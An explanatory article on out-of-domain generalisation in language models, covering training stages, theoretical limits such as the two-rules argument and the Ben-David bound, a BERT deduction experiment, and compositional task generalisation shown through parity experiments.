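# Out-of-domain generalisation in language models: when a test needs reasoning the training data lacks

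## Tasks, domains and types of reasoning

Out-of-domain generalisation is the ability of a trained model to do well on problems unlike those in its training data. For a language model, the problems may differ only in subject or length, or they may need a kind of reasoning that none of the training examples required. Such problems are common in practice because developers train a model on a finite set of examples and people then use it for whatever they need. Researchers ask whether any dataset could cover every kind of reasoning, how to test a model on a kind that its training left out, and whether it helps to train on the reasons for answers as well as the answers.

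### How developers train a language model

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and they gain most of their general knowledge at this stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and code for every training stage of the models in *Olmo 3*, which few developers do. These models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by another 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" data chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. The midtraining data already included worked reasoning.

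Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies questions with example answers, and the model learns to reproduce the answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the example answers with an automatic check. The model makes its own attempts at each question, the check marks them right or wrong, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Mathematics and programming suit RLVR because a computer can compare a number with the correct answer or run code. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through SFT, then a stage that used pairs of better and worse answers, and finally RLVR.

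Chain of thought (CoT) is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model performs a fixed depth of computation for each token, so a problem whose number of steps grows with its size will eventually need more computation than a single pass provides. Written steps let the model store partial results and continue computing for as long as the problem requires.

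Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on small puzzles like this one: "If it rains, the grass and the road get wet. If the sprinkler runs, the grass gets wet. If the grass is wet, the dog comes in muddy. It is raining. Does the dog come in muddy?"

In label-only training, the training set pairs this puzzle with just the answer "yes". In explanation training, it also includes the reasoning: rain wets the grass, and wet grass means a muddy dog. An explanation can be anything from one sentence to a trace of several thousand tokens with false starts and corrections. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) took about 17,000 symbolic puzzles that came with only answers and had two larger models write out solutions. These averaged between 544 and 5,631 tokens, depending on the puzzle and the model that wrote them.

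Explanations in a training set can be poor. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one of the two models that wrote the explanations for Cao and colleagues, solved only 16% of the test puzzles in the hardest category, and the team discarded solutions only when they were very short. Many of that model's explanations were therefore probably wrong. RLVR fits neither label, because its data contain no explanations but the model writes its own, and training reinforces those that end in a right answer.

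### What varies from one problem to the next

A task is a rule that determines which outputs are correct for which inputs. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another is a task, and so is deciding whether a review is favourable. The same input can have different correct outputs under different tasks. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a sentence that is labelled negative for sentiment but positive for toxicity.

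A domain is a subject area or a source of data, such as law, film reviews or telephone calls. Hupkes and colleagues say that the word has no precise definition, but in practice it refers to texts that are similar in topic or style. The same sentence can imply different things in different domains. For example, "It doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review.

A reasoning type is the kind of inference that a task needs, whatever the subject. In deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are, as in the puzzle about the dog. Induction is inferring a general pattern from instances; in the inductive puzzles that Cao and colleagues used, the solver has to find the next number in a sequence. Abduction, or inference to the best explanation, is inferring what would best account for an observation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,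 someone learns that Tim and Harry have just been jogging together and concludes that they are friends again, because that would best explain the jogging. Philosophers usually treat these as the three major types, but researchers also speak of analogy and of backtracking search, in which the solver follows a path to a dead end and returns to try another.

Domain and reasoning type vary independently. A lawyer may ask whether a tenant three months in arrears falls under a statute that allows eviction after two. A doctor may ask whether a patient with kidney failure can take a drug that the guidelines forbid in kidney failure. Both questions need little more than deduction. If the lawyer next asks whether an old ruling on bicycles should govern electric scooters, the domain is still law, but the answer requires an analogy between bicycles and scooters as well as deduction from the ruling. A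 model's training data could include many statutes but very few questions that need this kind of analogy.

Studies do not always separate domain from type of reasoning. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, sort whole domains by reasoning pattern. They class mathematics and code as "structured", because their solutions follow fixed logical steps, and law, finance and medicine as "unstructured", because they call for interpretation and broad knowledge. This is a fair description of typical problems, but it would put the eviction question in the unstructured group even though its logic is as rigid as anything in algebra. When a model trained on mathematics does badly on law, it is hard to tell from such a comparison whether the model lacked the legal knowledge or the type of inference.

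### Three ways a test can depart from the training data

Machine learning researchers usually assume that training and test items come from the same distribution. For an input x and its output y, this is the joint distribution p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), where p(x) describes which inputs occur and p(y | x), the task, describes which outputs go with them. Researchers satisfy the assumption by shuffling one dataset and keeping a random part, the held-out set, out of training. Each held-out puzzle here is new but, like the training puzzles, has three or four rules about weather and dogs and a question about what follows.

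High scores on a randomly split test set can be misleading. Hupkes and colleagues describe popular natural language inference datasets in which a negation in the second sentence made the label "contradiction" more likely. Models learned to predict labels from the second sentence alone. A random split puts the same pattern in the test items, so the score does not show whether a model relies on it.

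A model trained on puzzles with at most five rules might be tested on one with thirty. The inputs are new, but the same procedure still determines the right answer. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. Changing the puzzles' subject from wet grass to contract clauses would usually count as covariate shift too. A model that learned the procedure should handle both changes if it has room to write out its steps. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical version in *OMEGA*, where the training problems involve counting the rectangles inside an octagon and the test problems involve counting those inside a twelve-sided figure.

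A test can also set a new task made of known steps, which researchers call composition. Suppose the training data also includes puzzles that ask whether two statements contradict each other, and the test asks whether a list of rules and facts contradicts itself. The model has to derive what follows from the list and then compare the results. It has practised each step, but never both in one problem. Sun and colleagues train a model separately on finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and the roots of a polynomial, then test it on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

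The last way a test can differ from the training data is by needing a reasoning step that the training never included. Consider the question *The grass is wet this morning, and so is the road. What happened?* The solver cannot deduce the answer, because the rules run from causes to effects and wet grass does not prove rain. It has to propose rain and the sprinkler as possible explanations, notice that rain would also explain the wet road, and prefer rain for that reason. Puzzles that only ask what follows from the rules give no practice in proposing or ranking explanations. The closest case in *OMEGA* involves a new strategy. The model trains on word-counting problems that can be solved by listing cases, and the test problems call for counting too many arrangements and then subtracting the invalid ones.

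The distinction between composing known steps and needing a missing one depends on how finely one divides the steps. A solver could find the cause of the wet grass by assuming each candidate in turn, deducing its consequences and checking them against what happened. Described this way, abduction is mostly repeated deduction followed by a comparison. The abductive puzzles of Cao and colleagues suit this approach, since the solver must find which truth values for some hidden facts would make a given goal true. A deduction-trained model that solves them may have learned a new type of inference, or it may be using deduction in a new way.

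The notation of distributions does not distinguish composed tasks from tasks with a missing step, because both change p(y | x) and the formula has no term for the steps between input and output. Prompting makes the distinction even less clear. Hupkes and colleagues note that once the instructions are part of the input, a change of task becomes a different kind of shift, which a model can handle without further training. Formally, a request for an explanation can then be another unfamiliar input to a model that answers questions of all kinds. A researcher therefore has to analyse the steps of the task itself to say that a test needs unseen reasoning.

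### New to fine-tuning and new to the model

In most papers "out-of-domain" means outside the data of the training stage under study, usually fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues, for example, examine a model whose RLVR data were all mathematical and class law, medicine and programming as out-of-domain. All their starting models had already had some training beyond pretraining, so the model may already have been trained on all of these subjects. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned models on up to 128 examples from one sentence-inference dataset and treated seven other datasets as out-of-distribution. They say they do not know whether those seven were in the models' pretraining data, and their checks for contamination (test material in training data) were mostly inconclusive.

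Researchers follow this convention for a practical reason. They choose the fine-tuning data and can compare it with the test item by item, while the pretraining corpus is normally someone else's and often secret. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), thirteen developers averaged 41 points out of 100, and training data was among the areas where they scored poorly. Developers can publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, without publishing its data. DeepSeek and Alibaba release weights but scored 32 and 26.

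California and the European Union now require developers to summarise their training data, but Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, finds the early disclosures broad and vague. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, in datasets of "trillions of tokens". OpenAI's separate *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the types and quantities of data used to train that model. Readers cannot tell from such a summary whether a corpus contained ten thousand puzzles about wet grass. Checking is difficult even when the data are fully disclosed. Boglioni and colleagues searched the public training data of OLMo2, an earlier model in the Olmo line, for the test sets and found this harder than they had expected.

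A task can be absent from the fine-tuning data but familiar to the model from pretraining, and this affects what a good score means. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain kind with one that has seen ten thousand. The next problem may require real multi-step reasoning from the first model, but little more than completing a familiar pattern from the second. If the deduction-trained model finds the best explanation for the wet grass, the deductive training may have taught it something general. But the model may already have learned the skill in pretraining, from detective stories and medical case reports, and fine-tuning may only have made it more likely to use that skill, or had no effect. Comparing the model's scores before and after fine-tuning shows whether fine-tuning changed the score, but not where the skill came from.

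Truly out-of-distribution data are very hard to define for a heavily pretrained model. *At the Edge of Understanding*, a 2026 paper on the limits of transformer generalisation, avoids this problem by using a model whose whole training history is known. The model is trained from scratch on simple machine-written stories with essentially no spelling mistakes, so typos are truly out-of-distribution for it.

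Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, did the same for reasoning. They pretrained models of 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems with up to twenty operations in one story setting, and varied how many simple two-operation problems the models saw in a second setting. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems, half from each setting. The models failed to transfer their skill to the second setting when it made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, even though half of the reinforcement learning problems came from it. When it made up 1%, they improved greatly there, even on problems with twenty operations. This is probably because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward, and a model with almost no pretraining in a setting rarely succeeds there.

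These models are tiny and the two settings differ only in their story, so the 1% figure does not establish a threshold for large models or for a type of inference missing from the training data. Still, the second setting was in-domain for the reinforcement learning in every run, so knowing that would not have been enough to predict which runs succeeded.

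## Why no dataset can list every type of reasoning

A developer who wants a model to cope with unfamiliar problems might try to collect training examples of every kind of reasoning. There is a simple argument that this cannot work, however large the collection:

1. Every training set is finite.
2. There is no limit to the tasks that people can set, and some tasks need kinds of inference that nobody has thought to write examples of.
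3. So every training set leaves out the reasoning that some tasks need.
4. Nobody can count on a model to do reasoning that its training set left out.
5. Therefore every model will fail on some of the tasks that people set.

The argument runs together three claims:

- (a) No finite dataset lists every task.
- (b) A learner trained on a list of tasks has no guarantee of doing well outside it.
- (c) Such a learner will in fact do badly outside it.

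Steps 1 to 3 amount to claim (a), and step 4 amounts to claim (b). The conclusion also depends on claim (c), which does not follow from (a) and (b).

No dataset can list every type of reasoning because there are too many possible tasks. Just 300 yes-or-no questions allow 2^300 different rules for which answers are right, and each rule is a separate task. That is about 2 × 10^90 tasks, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these rules are arbitrary and unwanted, but people can always extend or combine the useful ones to make another.

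Whether a dataset can list every type of reasoning depends on what counts as a type. If deduction, induction and abduction are the only types, three puzzles could cover them all, though we wouldn't expect a model trained on only three puzzles to reason well. If every new proof strategy counts as a type, the list never ends. But a learner can do well without a complete list, depending on which rule it learns from its examples. A child who has learned column addition, for instance, can do sums that appear in no textbook.

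### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose a developer trains a model on puzzles like the one about the muddy dog. Every puzzle states some causes, such as rain or a running sprinkler, and asks whether some effect occurs. At least two rules give the right answer to all of them:

- *Strict rule:* answer yes if the statement follows from the facts and rules in the puzzle, and otherwise no.
- *Lenient rule:* answer yes if the statement follows, or if it is the best explanation of the facts. Otherwise answer no.

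In the training puzzles, the statement is always about a possible effect of the facts and never explains them, so the two rules agree. Then a user asks, "The grass is wet this morning, and so is the road. Did it rain?" Under the strict rule, the answer is no, because something else could have wet them both. Under the lenient rule, it is yes, because rain is the best explanation. If every test puzzle is like this one, with a cause that best explains the facts but does not follow from them, the two rules give opposite answers throughout the test.

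The training puzzles and answers are the same whichever rule the users have in mind, so training produces the same model. Each test answer it gives is right under exactly one of the rules. If it answers yes to 30 of 100 test puzzles, it makes 30 errors under the strict rule and 70 under the lenient one. A model with error e under one rule has error 1 − e under the other, so at least one of the two errors is 50% or more. More training puzzles of the same kind don't help, because both rules fit those too. Random guessing doesn't avoid the problem, because its expected error is 50% under both rules.

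Zhao (2026) proves a general version in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning. It requires only a set of inputs that occur in use but never in training, and that could have any labels. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) adds randomness in the choice of training examples. It proves that, for any learner and any sample size, at least one of the two rules gives the learner at least a 50% chance of exceeding the error its users will tolerate.

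Showing the learner the test questions without their answers may not help. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example with points in a plane, where the learner must decide whether to predict the label from a point's horizontal or vertical position. The training and test data differ only in how the test points are labelled, so no number of unlabelled test points can show which one to use. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that two labellings can both be compatible with everything the developer has seen and still give the same model different error rates, so the developer cannot work out how badly the model is doing either.

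In the worst case, a learner treats every possible rule as a candidate. The survey *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) explains that the data then contain no information about the labels of inputs the learner has not seen. If all the rules are also equally likely, every learner has an expected error of exactly 50% on unseen yes-or-no questions.

This establishes claim (b) but not claim (c). The proof shows that any learner does badly under one of two rules, but not which one users want. If they want the strict rule and the model happens to follow it, the model makes no errors on the new puzzles, even though nothing guaranteed its success. To show that models will actually fail, we need experiments showing that they tend to learn the wrong rules for the tasks people set.

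### The Ben-David bound and the impossibility theorems

A guarantee is possible if the training and test problems are alike in the right ways. Shai Ben-David and colleagues worked out one version of this in 2010, for tasks with two possible answers. Theorists call the training domain the source, S, and the test domain the target, T. Let H be the set of rules that the learner can choose from. Then every rule h in H satisfies

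ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ*

The source error ε_S(h) is the share of source questions that h gets wrong, and ε_T(h) is the same for the target.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how different the two domains are for this learner. Two rules in H may disagree at different rates on source and target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two rates across all pairs of rules. It does not depend on the right answers, so a developer can estimate it from unlabelled questions.

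The last term, λ*, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in H achieves. It is near zero if some rule in H does well in both domains.

Let h* be the best shared rule. The target error of h is at most the rate at which h disagrees with h* on the target, plus the target error of h*. By the definition of d, the disagreement on the target exceeds the disagreement on the source by at most ½ d(S, T). On a source question, h and h* can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so their source disagreement is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these bounds shows that the target error of h is at most its source error, plus ½ d(S, T), plus λ*, which is the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

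A new type of reasoning makes λ* large if no rule in H handles both the old type and the new one. Suppose that users want the lenient rule, that the right answer to half of the training puzzles is yes, and that a very limited learner can choose only between the strict rule and answering yes to everything. The strict rule gets none of the source puzzles wrong and all of the target ones, for a total error of 1. Answering yes to everything gets half the source wrong and none of the target, for a total of 0.5, so λ* is 0.5. The divergence is 1, because the two rules disagree on half the source puzzles and all the target ones. Adding the strict rule's source error, half the divergence and λ* gives a bound of 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is uninformative because an error rate can never exceed 1.

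Adding the lenient rule to H lowers λ* to zero, because that rule is right everywhere. But the strict and lenient rules never disagree on the source and always disagree on the target, so half the divergence rises to 1 and the bound still gives no guarantee. A large neural network is probably closer to this case, because it can represent a vast number of rules. Some setting of its weights may well handle both kinds of puzzle, but the training data are not enough to identify it. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same trade-off with two overlapping clouds of points. The divergence between them is small for a learner that can only draw straight lines and much larger for one that can draw curves.

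The bound is an upper limit, so the error can be low even when the bound is large. The developer also usually needs some labelled target questions to estimate λ*, but doesn't have them when the type of reasoning is new.

Redko and colleagues report theorems by Ben-David and colleagues showing that even a cleverer method needs both a small divergence and a good shared rule. The theorems assume that the learner gets labelled source questions and unlabelled target questions, but no labelled target questions. They also assume covariate shift, meaning that the same labelling rule governs both domains. If λ* is small but the divergence may be large, or the reverse, then for every learner and every sample size there is some labelling rule that gives the learner at least a 50% chance of getting at least half the target wrong.

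One of their examples can be pictured as a long street. The odd-numbered houses are the training set, all labelled "no", and the even-numbered houses are the test set, all labelled "yes". The learner can only choose a cut-off, with "yes" for the houses before it and "no" for the houses after it. Both sets are spread along the street in the same way, so the divergence is tiny. A cut-off at the start of the street is perfect for the odd houses, and one at the far end is perfect for the even houses. But the cut-off that suits the odd houses is wrong for all the even ones, and λ* is close to 1.

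Even when a good rule exists and the domains look alike, the learner may need an enormous amount of data. In a case that Ben-David and Urner studied in 2012, all the target inputs have the same label, so a single labelled target example would show whether it is yes or no. Without one, if there are a trillion possible inputs and the permitted error and permitted chance of failure add up to 0.1, their formula requires at least 890,000 examples from the source and the unlabelled target combined.

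These worst-case results make claim (b) more precise by showing that, for each learner, someone could choose a rule that makes it fail. They do not show that the tasks people set follow such rules.

### An early experiment with BERT

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives evidence of a model learning the wrong rule from its training data. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on small logic problems. Each problem gave some facts about a person ("Alice is smart"), some rules ("If smart and cautious, sad") and a statement to prove, which BERT had to label true or false. The problems used up to 30 adjectives and 120 rules, and the shortest solutions took between zero and six steps.

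BERT was capable of solving the deduction problems. The team worked out by hand a set of weights that made each layer of the network carry out one round of deduction, and this version solved every problem of up to ten steps. This left open whether ordinary training would find an equivalent solution.

They generated problems in two ways. In the "rules first" method, a program picked facts and rules at random and then computed which statements were true. In the "labels first" method, the program picked at random which statements would be true and then chose facts and rules to match. Either method could produce any problem in the space. They generated 560,000 problems with each method, and later made a variant of "labels first" in which true statements tended to have more alternative proofs. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score about 50.

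| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Variant of labels first | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

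Training on both kinds of problem gave near-perfect scores on both, but with the slight variant, scores on six-step problems fell back to near chance.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by statistical features, which are properties of a problem that predict its answer without proving it. The number of rules is one such feature, because the more rules a problem has, the more likely it is that some chain of them reaches the statement. The answer was "true" for 93% of the "rules first" problems with 80 rules. When the team rebalanced the training data so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer for most problems, BERT's accuracy on six-step "labels first" problems rose from 57% to 68%, which suggests that it had been relying on the number of rules.

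The team could not remove every feature that predicts the answer. Combinations of features predict it better than single features do, and balancing them means discarding more data. To balance one combination of three features, the team would have needed to generate at least 56 times as many problems.

Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022), in *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, found a similar pattern in three other models. The models had to decide whether sets of sentences like "Every artist is a beekeeper" were consistent. Models trained mostly on easy contradictions were on average 25 percentage points worse at spotting contradictions that took a long proof. Models trained on hard contradictions did well on even harder ones but lost accuracy on the easy ones, which suggests they had not learned the logic.

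These failures differ from the one in the two-rules proof. BERT's training could have included any problem in the space, so no region lacked evidence. Only the correct rule fits every possible example, but training did not find it. The tests did not need a new type of reasoning either, since every problem was deductive. The experiment therefore shows that a model can fail on a familiar type of reasoning for reasons unrelated to an incomplete list of reasoning types.

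Zhang and colleagues' result with BERT is weak evidence about how often later models fail. They expected it to extend to other neural models, but BERT answered in a single pass and learned from labels alone, while later models can write out their steps and have had far more pretraining. Schlegel and colleagues say that, despite their own result, some other architecture might still do well. However, the statistical features come from the logic problems themselves, so any model trained on labelled problems could learn them. A high score on problems from the same generator as the training data is therefore still poor evidence that a model has learned to deduce.

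### Does a changing world make success impossible?

Some philosophers draw a much stronger conclusion than claim (b). In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, partly because training data can never represent the situations in which people will use a model.

The argument relies on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over all the runs that could have occurred. A borrowed example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. Averaged over all possible gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a gain and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so over time almost every gambler loses about 5% a round. Someone who knew only the average over gamblers would badly misjudge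 what happens to almost any one of them.

The argument has three steps. Machine learning minimises the average error on a sample, which is sound only if the model will later be used on data from the same distribution. Human beings and their surroundings are complex, non-ergodic systems, so the later distribution always differs from the one in training. A low training error therefore does not guarantee good performance later, and nobody can adequately sample the data that human intelligence generates.

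Claim (b), the statement about guarantees, is correct if the distributions differ without limit. But a process can be non-ergodic without a change of distribution. Suppose someone picks one of two bent coins, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and tosses it forever. This process is non-ergodic because the long-run share of heads is either 90% or 10%, never the 50% average over both coins. Yet anyone who has watched twenty tosses can predict the rest fairly well. The gambling example is also learnable, since each round follows the same simple rule.

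Landgrebe and Smith anticipate part of this reply. They say the gambling example does not generalise, because real complex systems lack the recurrent patterns that would make them predictable. Their argument then depends on how regular human affairs are, which is an empirical question. They accept that language models are workable partial models of some of this regularity, such as most of syntax.

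Getting from "no guarantee" to "impossible" requires a further premise, that a learner can succeed only where the statistics guarantee success. The two-rules proof doesn't support that premise, because a learner with a suitable bias can be right about inputs its data did not cover. Landgrebe and Smith also provide a counterexample when they say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. A brain has had only finite experience, so having only finite experience in a non-ergodic world does not rule out success.

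Landgrebe and Smith answer that a brain is itself a complex system, which no mathematical model can capture, while a computer can only run mathematical models. The theory of training and test distributions has no bearing on this argument, which depends on whether a machine needs a model of the whole human system to match what that system can do. Chess programs beat grandmasters without modelling their brains, so a machine does not always need one. Landgrebe and Smith would reply that chess, unlike conversation, is a closed game with fixed rules, and the chess example alone does not answer that objection.

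They also criticise the evidence from benchmarks, mainly because test items leak into training data. They accept that flawed benchmarks do not prove their thesis, and that models still make measurable, if smaller, progress on tests that resist contamination. But they predict that on held-out and constantly renewed tests, machines will fail on token sequences absent from their training material. Read literally, this prediction is already false, because almost any prompt of a few hundred words is a new sequence of tokens, and models routinely answer such prompts. The prediction is more interesting if it refers to new kinds of problem, which would make it a version of claim (c) that experiments can test.

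### What escapes the argument

The two-rules proof treats both rules as possible, but real learners have biases that make some rules more likely than others. A common assumption is that simple rules are more likely to be right. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) uses a version of it. If every reasonably simple rule that fits the training data would also give the model a low error on the test data, then the error is probably low, because otherwise the true rule would have to be very complex. For the dog puzzles, this bias would favour the strict rule, which is shorter. That helps users who want proofs but misleads users who want explanations.

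Restricting the candidate rules can even restore a full guarantee of correct generalisation. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* covers a learner that chooses from a finite list of rules, one of which is right. If the training examples include, for every pair of rules, at least one input on which the two disagree, only the right rule fits all the labels. The learner will then make no errors on other inputs, however much they differ from the training examples.

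For a fine-tuned language model, much of the bias comes from pretraining, which may already favour the lenient reading of "Did it rain?" Two models fine-tuned on the same data can therefore generalise differently. Claim (b) still applies to pretraining and fine-tuning taken together.

Tasks can also share structure. Zhao describes a toy case with two features, one that determines the label in every environment and one that only tends to match it. The data can show which feature determines the label if the match is closer in some training environments than in others, but not if it is equally close in all of them. This is why a varied training set is useful even though it will never be complete. A few labelled questions about medical diagnosis might show that users want the best explanation. If they also want the best explanation for why grass is wet, the learner has enough information to answer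 that question without any examples about grass. When many tasks use the same few steps, a small number of training tasks can be enough for a very large family, as researchers have proved for some kinds of composition. Shared structure doesn't help with a step that none of the training tasks contain.

Finally, the proof assumes that the model gets only the bare question, but a user can add "Tell me the most likely cause, even if you can't prove it." That sentence distinguishes the two rules, and so does one worked example. Similarly, in the case that Ben-David and Urner studied, a single labelled target example can replace hundreds of thousands of others.

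An instruction helps only if the model can carry out the reasoning that the user asks for and has learned to follow requests of that kind. Formally, the instruction is part of the input, so the proof also applies to rules for following instructions. Two such rules could agree on every request in the training data and disagree on a new one.

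## How learned steps combine to solve unseen tasks

No dataset can include every task, but it may not need to. If most tasks are sequences of steps from a fairly short list, and the model can combine those steps, the training set only has to cover the steps. Similarly, someone who can chop, fry, boil and season can cook from thousands of recipes without having practised each one.

Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, worked out how many training tasks a model would need to solve unseen tasks by combining learned steps. Each task they study has T steps, with D possible operations at each step. A task is defined by the operation chosen at each step, so there are D^T tasks. Each operation computes the next result from the original input and the results of the earlier steps. The training examples show the result of every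 step.

One of their examples is a chain of translations. The input is a word, each step translates it into one of D languages, and the sequence of languages defines the task. Going from English to French to German and back to French turns "butterfly" into "papillon", "Schmetterling" and "papillon" again. With ten languages and five translations, there are 10^5 = 100,000 possible tasks.

### How many training tasks are enough

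Suppose a developer picks n training tasks at random, with every task in the class equally likely. The theorem requires

n ≥ D ln(100DT)

Ten operations and five steps give 100,000 possible tasks. Training on 86 of them (10 × ln 5,000 ≈ 85.2, rounded up) is enough for some learning method to identify all the operations of an unseen task with a probability of at least 98%.

The number comes from the chance that some operation never appears at some step in training. A random task leaves out a given operation at a given step, such as translating into German at step three, with probability 9/10. The probability that 86 random tasks all leave it out is 0.9^86, or about 1 in 8,600. There are 50 pairs of a step and an operation, so the chance that at least one pair is missing is at most 50 times as large, or about 0.6%. In general, this chance is at most DT(1 − 1/D)^n, which is less than DTe^(−n/D).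 Setting DTe^(−n/D) to 1% and solving for n gives the formula.

Longer tasks require only slightly more training tasks, because the number of steps, T, appears only inside the logarithm. With ten steps instead of five, there would be 10 billion possible tasks, but 93 training tasks would be enough.

The theorem also has conditions on what the learner starts with and what it gets:

- The learner has a finite list of candidate operations for each step, and the right ones are on it.
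- Any two of the D operations at a step lead to noticeably different results. If each operation has a single right result, the theorem's constant c is the smallest share of inputs on which swapping one operation for another changes the result.
- The learner gets unlimited examples of each training task, so it can work out exactly what each operation does.
- At test time, it gets at least 2 ln(100Tn)/c² worked demonstrations of the new task. With c = ½, that happens to be 86 as well.

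The third condition is less demanding than it sounds. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove a second version that needs only finitely many examples, provided every wrong candidate differs from the right operation by a fixed margin. With 1,000 candidates per step and a margin of ½, about 141 examples of each training task would be enough.

The demonstrations matter more. The new task is absent from the training data, but the learner still gets dozens of solved examples of it. These examples show which of the possible rules the user has in mind, so the learner avoids the problem in the two-rules proof.

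### One missing operation

If one of the ten operations is missing from the training data at every step, 59,049 of the 100,000 tasks (0.9^5, or about 59%) don't use it, and 76 training tasks would be enough for these. The other 40,951 need a step that the training never included, and the theorem gives no guarantee for any of them. More training tasks from the same source don't help, because they all lack the same operation.

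A gap like this matters more for longer tasks. With ten steps, 65% of tasks would need the missing operation at least once.

In the wet-grass example, the missing operation might be proposing a cause for an observation. A model might still succeed on tasks that call for this operation, either because it learned it in pretraining or because it used deduction instead, but the 86 training tasks would give no reason to expect either.

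### The parity experiment

The theorem applies to a purpose-built method that compares candidate operations one by one, so Abedsoltan and colleagues also tested whether small transformers, the type of network behind language models, could do the same. They used parity tasks, where each input is a string of 0s and 1s and each task has its own secret positions in the string. The right answer is 1 if the secret positions contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise.

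With ten digits and two secret positions, there are 45 tasks. The team held some of them out and trained models from scratch on varying numbers of the rest. Each prompt gave demonstrations of one task and then a new string to answer, so the model had to work out the secret positions from the demonstrations. In the chain-of-thought version, every answer gave the digit at the first secret position and then the parity of the two secret digits.

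Suppose the secret positions are 3 and 8, and one demonstration uses the string 0110001010. Without the written step, the answer is "1", which means that exactly one of the two secret digits is a 1. That is true of 24 of the 45 possible pairs. With the written step, the answer is "1, 1", so the first secret digit must be a 1 and the second must be a 0. That leaves four candidate positions for the first and six for the second. The model can search for each position separately, and each further demonstration rules out about half of the remaining candidates.

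Models with chain of thought approached perfect accuracy on the held-out tasks as the number of training tasks grew, while models without it did only slightly better than guessing, however many tasks they trained on. The theory explains this difference. Without a written step, a parity task is a single step with 45 possible operations, so every held-out task is an operation the model never saw in training. With the written step, the task becomes two steps with at most ten possible operations each, and the training tasks can cover all of them.

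However, the comparison overstates how much of the difference comes from the tasks being new. As the number of training tasks grew, models without chain of thought also struggled with new strings for tasks they had trained on. They were generally bad at inferring parity rules from demonstrations.

The result held in larger versions. With strings of 15 digits, 122 training tasks were enough for more than 95% accuracy on unseen tasks, whether there were three secret positions or seven. With seven, there are 6,435 possible tasks, so the models had trained on less than 2% of them. The team also trained a simple classifier to read the secret position for each step from the model's internal state as it wrote that step. In versions with three secret positions, the classifier was right 91% to 100% of the time, which suggests that the models identified each operation before carrying it out.

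### When most of the tasks are not enough

The training tasks in these experiments were a random sample, but Abedsoltan and colleagues then chose them to leave a particular gap. They used ten digits and three secret positions, listed in increasing order, which gives 120 tasks. When they removed the 20 tasks whose second secret position was 5 and trained on the other 100, the model's accuracy on the missing tasks was 45.6%, no better than guessing. When they instead removed the eight tasks that included both position 4 and position 6, accuracy on the missing tasks was 96.2%.

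The first gap removed an operation from the training data, at least as the theorem counts operations, because no training task used digit 5 at step two. The second gap removed only a combination, because the model had practised using positions 4 and 6 in each role the test required, but never both in one task.

A person would hardly see this as a gap, because the training tasks still included position 5 as the first or third secret position, and reading the fifth digit is the same action at any step. But the model apparently learned that action separately for each step. A researcher who lists the steps of a task can therefore think the training data cover them all when one is missing for the model.

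### How errors add up

Abedsoltan and colleagues found the same kind of generalisation in chains of additions and multiplications, where a few hundred training tasks were enough to cover a class of more than 33 million. But in the translation tasks, the number of training tasks needed grew in proportion to the number of steps, much faster than the formula predicts. They suspect that small errors build up along the chain. The theorem does not account for such errors because it assumes unlimited examples.

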